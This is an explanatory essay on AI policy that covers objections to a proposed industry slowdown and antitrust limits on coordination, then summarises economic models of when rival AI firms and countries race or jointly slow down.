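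China's reaction to Amodei's plan was hostile. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook", though this attribution is second-hand and may be unreliable. He also quotes the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, which described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and exclude China from global AI governance. That complaint has some basis, because Amodei wants to negotiate with China but also to restrict its access to chips so that it can't overtake the United States during a slowdown. China's government could see a safety agreement on those terms as an agreement to stay behind. However, the *Global Times* isn't an official government voice, and its criticism of this plan doesn't rule out a different agreement. Later in September, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

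### Who writes the rules, and who can afford them

Another objection is that the companies asking for rules will benefit from them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, argued that rules for companies with "armies of lawyers" would let the leaders keep new competitors out. As a hypothetical example, if audits, security and evaluators cost each developer $100 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of its revenue on them, while a newcomer with $200 million would spend half.

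The timing of Anthropic's proposal adds to the suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when it called for a slowdown. A leader can gain from a rule that keeps everyone in their current position. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the six-week delay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

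Le Pogam also worries that a government that can forbid a model for safety reasons might forbid one because it dislikes the company or its politics. He says Amodei writes a great deal about making AI systems trustworthy but nothing about making sure the officials who could switch them off can be trusted.

Some details of Amodei's proposal are hard to explain as self-protection. As thezvi quotes him, he wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he wants companies that comply to remain open to lawsuits over harm they cause. A company that wanted a legal shield would have asked for the opposite on both points. The waiting period may also hurt the leader more than its rivals, because the company with the best model gains most from using it to build the next one. The proposed rules apply to frontier developers, so a startup that builds products on their models would avoid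 most of the burden.

Those replies don't help a newcomer that wants to reach the frontier itself. Lawmakers could reduce its costs by paying for the evaluators from public funds or by charging companies in proportion to their revenue. They could also keep the leading companies from choosing the thresholds. OpenAI, for example, understands its own perplexity figures better than anyone and may favour a measure that suits its models, even without dishonest intent. Karpf and Amodei disagree less about regulation than about who should direct it, since Amodei also says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

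### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Amodei admits that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging" and would need government support. He doesn't say which laws he means, but competition law is the obvious obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If six companies agreed to release no new models for six months, the effect would be the same as when a cartel limits production, because customers would have fewer products to choose from and the companies could keep charging for the old ones.

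Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. American engineers banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that Congress, not the profession, decides whether competition is good for the public. Companies can also use joint restraint to delay protections for the public. In 1969 the US government accused the big car makers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case by agreeing not to do so. AI companies that agreed on the pace of safety work could likewise protect the slowest company among them.

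Much of what the companies have proposed is probably legal. Courts often accept common technical standards that improve a product without fixing its price or limiting supply. Companies can probably share reports of dangerous incidents or adopt the same test, provided they don't use that cooperation to settle prices or release dates. Each company can also slow down on its own and say so publicly, as Anthropic did. An agreement on how fast everyone may train or release models would do the most to stop a race, but it also carries the greatest legal risk.

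The companies could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, but a favourable answer wouldn't stop a customer from suing. Trump's signature on the Accord couldn't exempt them from antitrust law either, because a president needs authority from Congress to do that. Congress could exempt a narrow, publicly supervised agreement, or require the waiting period directly. A company that waits 60 days because a statute requires it isn't conspiring with its rivals, and it knows that its American rivals have to wait too.

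## Models of when rival AI firms slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) started from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin*, which models two firms that race until they choose to stop. Two months later they published a second model, of when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

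### Two firms and a moving safety line

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes the second model, in which each firm can develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and can change speed at any moment. A safety line, representing the state of safety research, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The firms are safe as long as the more capable one stays on or below the line. If it is above the line, a disaster may strike and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard is the rate at which disaster arrives, given that it hasn't happened yet. A firm that pauses above the line still faces the hazard until the line catches up.

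A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β, where α is larger than β. If both firms race, meaning they develop at full speed, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace, meaning they move at the speed of the safety line, g, their profits grow at g(α − β).

Suppose the firms are level and exactly on the line, and the hazard is the same, λ (lambda), everywhere above it. Let r be the rate at which they discount the future. Measured in years of current profit, joint pacing is worth

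P = 1/[r − g(α − β)],

because the firms stay on the line and never face a disaster. Joint racing is worth

R = 1/[r + λ − (α − β)],

because a hazard of λ lowers the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The left side is the hazard that the firms avoid when both slow down, and the right side is the profit growth that each gives up. With invented values of α = 0.6, β = 0.4, r = 0.3 and g = 0.5, each firm gives up profit growth of 10% a year, so both are better off slowing down together if the hazard is above 10% a year.

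### Racing, pacing or either

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, both firms also preferred mutual testing, but both skipped the test. Pacing can last here because each firm sees the other's capability immediately. If one firm speeds up, the other can follow before falling behind, so the first firm ends up with the racing payoff R. Pacing can therefore be an equilibrium whenever P is at least R. If P is smaller, pacing can't last, because a firm that races forever gets at least R whatever its rival does.

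Whether racing can last depends on a different comparison. A firm that is slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down can still hold the frontier on the safety line until the rival catches up. In the meantime it avoids the hazard, but its profit grows at gα − β instead of α − β. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if

λ > (1 − g)α,

which is 30% a year in the example. This cutoff is higher than the one for joint pacing because a rival that also slowed down would take less of the firm's profit.

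| Hazard per year | Value if both race (years of current profit) | Value if both pace | Which can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 5 | Racing only |
| 20% | 3.3 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 40% | 2 | 5 | Pacing only |

Between 10% and 30%, the firms are in something like a stag hunt, and pacing is the better of the two equilibria. In Fudenberg and Koh's example in this range, the hazard rises with the distance above the line. A leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then races, earns only about 1.5% less than it would by racing throughout, but that loss is enough to keep both firms racing.

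In the first row, where the hazard is 5% a year, racing carries a 39% chance of disaster within ten years. Both firms still prefer to race because they earn more that way and count only their own profits, so this result should worry outsiders more than it worries the firms.

Pacing also has to begin early enough. By the model's formulas, evenly matched firms facing a hazard of 20% will wait for safety to catch up only if that takes no more than about 1.6 years. If it would take longer, they prefer to race, because waiting would expose them to the hazard for too long. A leader must also accept losing its lead, because the model's pacing strategy lets the firm behind run at full speed until the two are level.

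Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the two cutoffs fall to 4% and 12%. But when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the line, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance, because racing firms then pull ahead of the line so slowly that they face little danger for a long time.

### How hidden progress undermines pacing

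Firms usually finish a model some time before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L during which a rival can't see a new model, and during which the model brings neither profit nor risk. A firm that breaks the agreement can race for a period L before its rival responds, which gives it a lasting lead of (1 − g)L. With a constant hazard, breaking away is then worth

1/a − (1/a − R) × exp(−aL), where a = r + λ − α + gβ.

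Pacing holds only if this is no more than P. In the example, the longest lag that allows pacing depends heavily on the hazard.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 12% | 6 months |
| 15% | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 2.9 years |
| 25% | 5.5 years |
| 30% or more | Any lag |

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting on internal models before release. Firms could then slow down together at lower hazards, but they might still race, since racing remains an equilibrium at every lag Fudenberg and Koh consider. The assumption that an unreleased model is harmless is doubtful, because it can cause an accident during training or testing.

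Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies the same problem between two countries that have agreed to pause. One is six months behind and, if it secretly continued development, would need 12 months to catch up. But both keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. A programme that started two years into the pause would need only 5.7 months, although the gap in capability hasn't changed.

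The less time a country has to respond to a secret advance, the more monitoring it takes to deter one. In Gan's example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the time to catch up falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 32, and doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. If both countries also carry out verified safety research, the agreement lasts until month 25. The AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China. Under Gan's assumptions, a pause that long would need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on the growth of computing power.

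### What makes a firm refuse a month's delay

Gan's model of competing AI companies gives less reason to hope for voluntary restraint. It covers the period from when AI systems can automate machine-learning engineering to when they surpass human scientists in every field. Each of N firms decides once how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable.

In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any firm destroys what all the firms have at stake. Otherwise, one firm wins a commercial prize. Each month's head start over a rival multiplies a firm's odds of winning by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

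Let V be the amount by which the total hazard over the period falls if every firm takes one month longer. If one firm alone waits a month, the total falls by only V/N, since the other firms' systems are as dangerous as before. The firm also loses a share r of its payoff because the payoff arrives later. Finally, its chance of winning the prize falls from 1/N by about κ(N − 1)/N². If π is the prize's share of everything at stake, this reduces the firm's expected payoff by a share κ(N − 1)π/N. It accepts the delay only if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N, or

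V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Under a common rule all the firms wait together. The total hazard falls by V and nobody's chance of winning changes, so the delay is worthwhile if

V ≥ r.

Gan assumes three firms, a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a prize that makes up half of what is at stake. A racing firm's hurdle is then 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25% a month, 33 times the 0.25% under a common rule. If a month's delay by all three firms would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 74%, V is 3.9%. This is above the hurdle under a common rule but below a racing firm's, so a common rule would include the delay, but no firm would accept it alone.

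| | Computing power spent on research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The figures in the first row are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that racing firms would use 50% of their computing power for research. The model then calculates how much the same firms would slow down under other conditions. Firms that use only 0.06% are still doing substantial research, because computing power doubles every six months in the model. By month 69, 0.06% of it is more than three times as much as 50% was at the start.

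The common rule serves the firms' joint interest. It leaves out both harm to anyone else and what customers gain from getting better systems sooner, so it isn't an estimate of the best speed for society.

### How much the prize explains

Firms in this model race because they want the prize for speed and because each ignores the part of the danger that falls on its rivals. The share of the extra risk attributed to the prize depends on which reason Gan removes first. Removing the prize first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each firm count all the danger that its own research creates, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the prize then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap.

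The order matters because the two reasons multiply. A firm that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to everything it gains from speed, including its chance of winning the prize.

The assumed danger matters too. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% probability of catastrophe for racing firms.

| Share of the gap that the prize explains | Racing carries a 75% risk | Racing carries a 25% risk |
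|---|---|---|
| Prize removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Prize removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

The 91% therefore doesn't mean that commercial rivalry causes nearly all the danger. If racing carries a risk below about 12%, no value of κ makes the firms choose the assumed speed. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for the risk of catastrophe. These estimates aren't for a full-speed race, but anyone who puts the risk of such a race that low would need a different model.

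### One firm's restraint and the Accord

If one of the three firms cuts its research to 0.06%, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this reduction is 27% of what a common rule would achieve. A pledge by all three to follow the common rule wouldn't hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

Gan finds that the White House Accord would not slow the race, even if it became law, because it sets no limit on speed. The Accord's audits might reduce the danger by making firms take more care, but the model can't show how well the audits would work.

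Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic than Gan about voluntary restraint, mainly because their firms can react to one another. Gan's firms fix their research spending for the whole period, so none of them can threaten to speed up if a rival does. A 75% risk over 18 months is equivalent to an average hazard rate of 0.92 a year. At that rate, in the constant-hazard version of Fudenberg and Koh's model with safety moving at half of full speed, racing could last only if a year of full-speed progress multiplied a firm's own profit by more than six.

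Real companies are somewhere between the two models, since they can change their plans within months but know much less about their rivals' internal work than about their rivals' released products.

### Rules that leave another choice free

Gan calculates what happens if every firm must devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%. If the firms kept devoting 50% to capability research, the probability of catastrophe in the model would be about 46%. But because a safer race is more attractive, the firms raise their research share to 75%, and the probability falls only to 53.6%. Combining the same safety requirement with a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1%.

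The firms can speed up this much because revenue from customers doesn't count in the model. They put 25% of their computing power into safety and 75% into research, which leaves none for serving customers. Real companies need that revenue, so they would probably speed up less and lose less of the improvement. Gan's result is therefore better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

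A rule can also affect how much safety work other firms do. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one company that builds a general AI system and a second that adapts it to a particular use, such as medicine. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. The first company raises safety from 0 to some level, and the second can then raise it further. Each company's cost is the square of the increase it makes.

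Suppose the final product earns as much revenue as its safety level and the companies split it equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety of 0.5. Each company earns 0.25 and pays 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875. Now suppose a regulator requires a safety of at least 0.38 from the specialist alone. The general company can add nothing and rely on the specialist to meet the requirement. Its profit then rises slightly to 0.19, while the product's safety falls to 0.38 and the specialist's profit falls to about 0.05.

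Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, if both companies get a share of the revenue and only the specialist is regulated, there is always some requirement below the unregulated level that lowers safety. In their worked example, a requirement of 0.49 reduces safety by only 0.01. A requirement at or above the unregulated level can't reduce safety. In a larger example with three specialists, a rule for the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe.

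Safety requirements for both companies can leave everyone better off. If the general company must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, the product is twice as safe as without regulation and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. They couldn't have agreed on this by themselves, because the specialist would have saved money by adding less safety than it promised. This gives companies an honest reason to ask for regulation, but only if customers notice and pay for safety.

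Governments can also try to influence safety by making computing power cheaper. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, firms divide the computing power they buy between performance and safety. Let Xₛ be the amount a firm spends on safety and Xₚ the amount it spends on performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to

Xₛ^α × Xₚ^(−θβ).

Here α measures how much computing power improves safety, and β measures how much it improves performance. They are unrelated to the α and β in Fudenberg and Koh's model. θ (theta) measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. If a firm doubles both kinds of spending, its odds are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, odds of 9 to 1 drop to about 7.6 to 1. With θ at 0.5, they rise to about 10.7 to 1.

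A general subsidy therefore makes disaster more likely when θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues find the same cutoff when they let identical firms choose how to divide their spending. Requiring the firm to spend part of the subsidy on safety might help, but the firm could offset this by spending less of its own money on safety.

Subsidising only the careful firm doesn't always work either. A small subsidy can push its rival to cut corners to keep up, while a very large one puts the rival out of contention and lets the winner concentrate on safety. If one firm is more careful because it would lose more from a disaster, subsidising the other is often safer. The less careful firm then feels less pressure to cut corners, and the careful firm gives up little safety to compete. Jensen and colleagues tested these results by computer for many combinations of values but didn't prove them,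 and they stress that moderate subsidies can do harm even where extreme ones help.

### When it helps to know what a rival is doing

Armstrong and colleagues found in 2013 that teams become less safe as they learn more about each other's capabilities, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model the problem is hidden progress. The results differ because each team in the 2013 race chooses its level of care only once. Knowing that a rival is close helps a team decide how much safety to give up, but the team can't use that knowledge to deter anyone. When firms can keep adjusting their speed, they can use the same knowledge to respond to a rival that breaks away, which makes breaking away less profitable.

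An agreement to slow down limits capability itself, so a report that proves one company is complying may also show a rival that it is behind. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned that companies might learn that they are behind from the results of dangerous-capability tests and give up safety to catch up. Evaluators could reduce this problem by reporting only whether each company is within the agreed limit, so that rivals would learn of a breach but not how close their capabilities are.

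Faster detection of a rival's decision to stop can do harm when firms don't fully trust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never start again, and its rival finds out only after a random delay. If detection is slow enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. In a second version of the model, each firm suspects that its rival may be irrational and never stop. With little trust, the firms always race to disaster, while with moderate trust they may either stop at once or race forever. Faster detection can at first make this worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Immediate stopping becomes possible again only when detection is fast enough.

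Sharing the technology itself works differently from watching a rival. If every firm in Gan's model published its research immediately, none could get ahead. Each firm's research would also make every firm's systems more dangerous, including its own, so the firm would take all of the added danger into account. Removing only the prize for speed reduces research spending to 0.33%, while full publication would reduce it to 0.06%, the level a common rule would set. Late or selective publication would bring back part of the race.

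Publishing research could also weaken an agreement between countries. In Gan's model of a pause, the country that is behind gets 81% of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. Faster spreading would help that country catch up sooner, leaving the leader less time to respond if the other country broke the agreement. A government that wants its own companies to share research but also wants to stay ahead of a foreign rival would have to keep the published research inside the country, which is hard when every company can read it.
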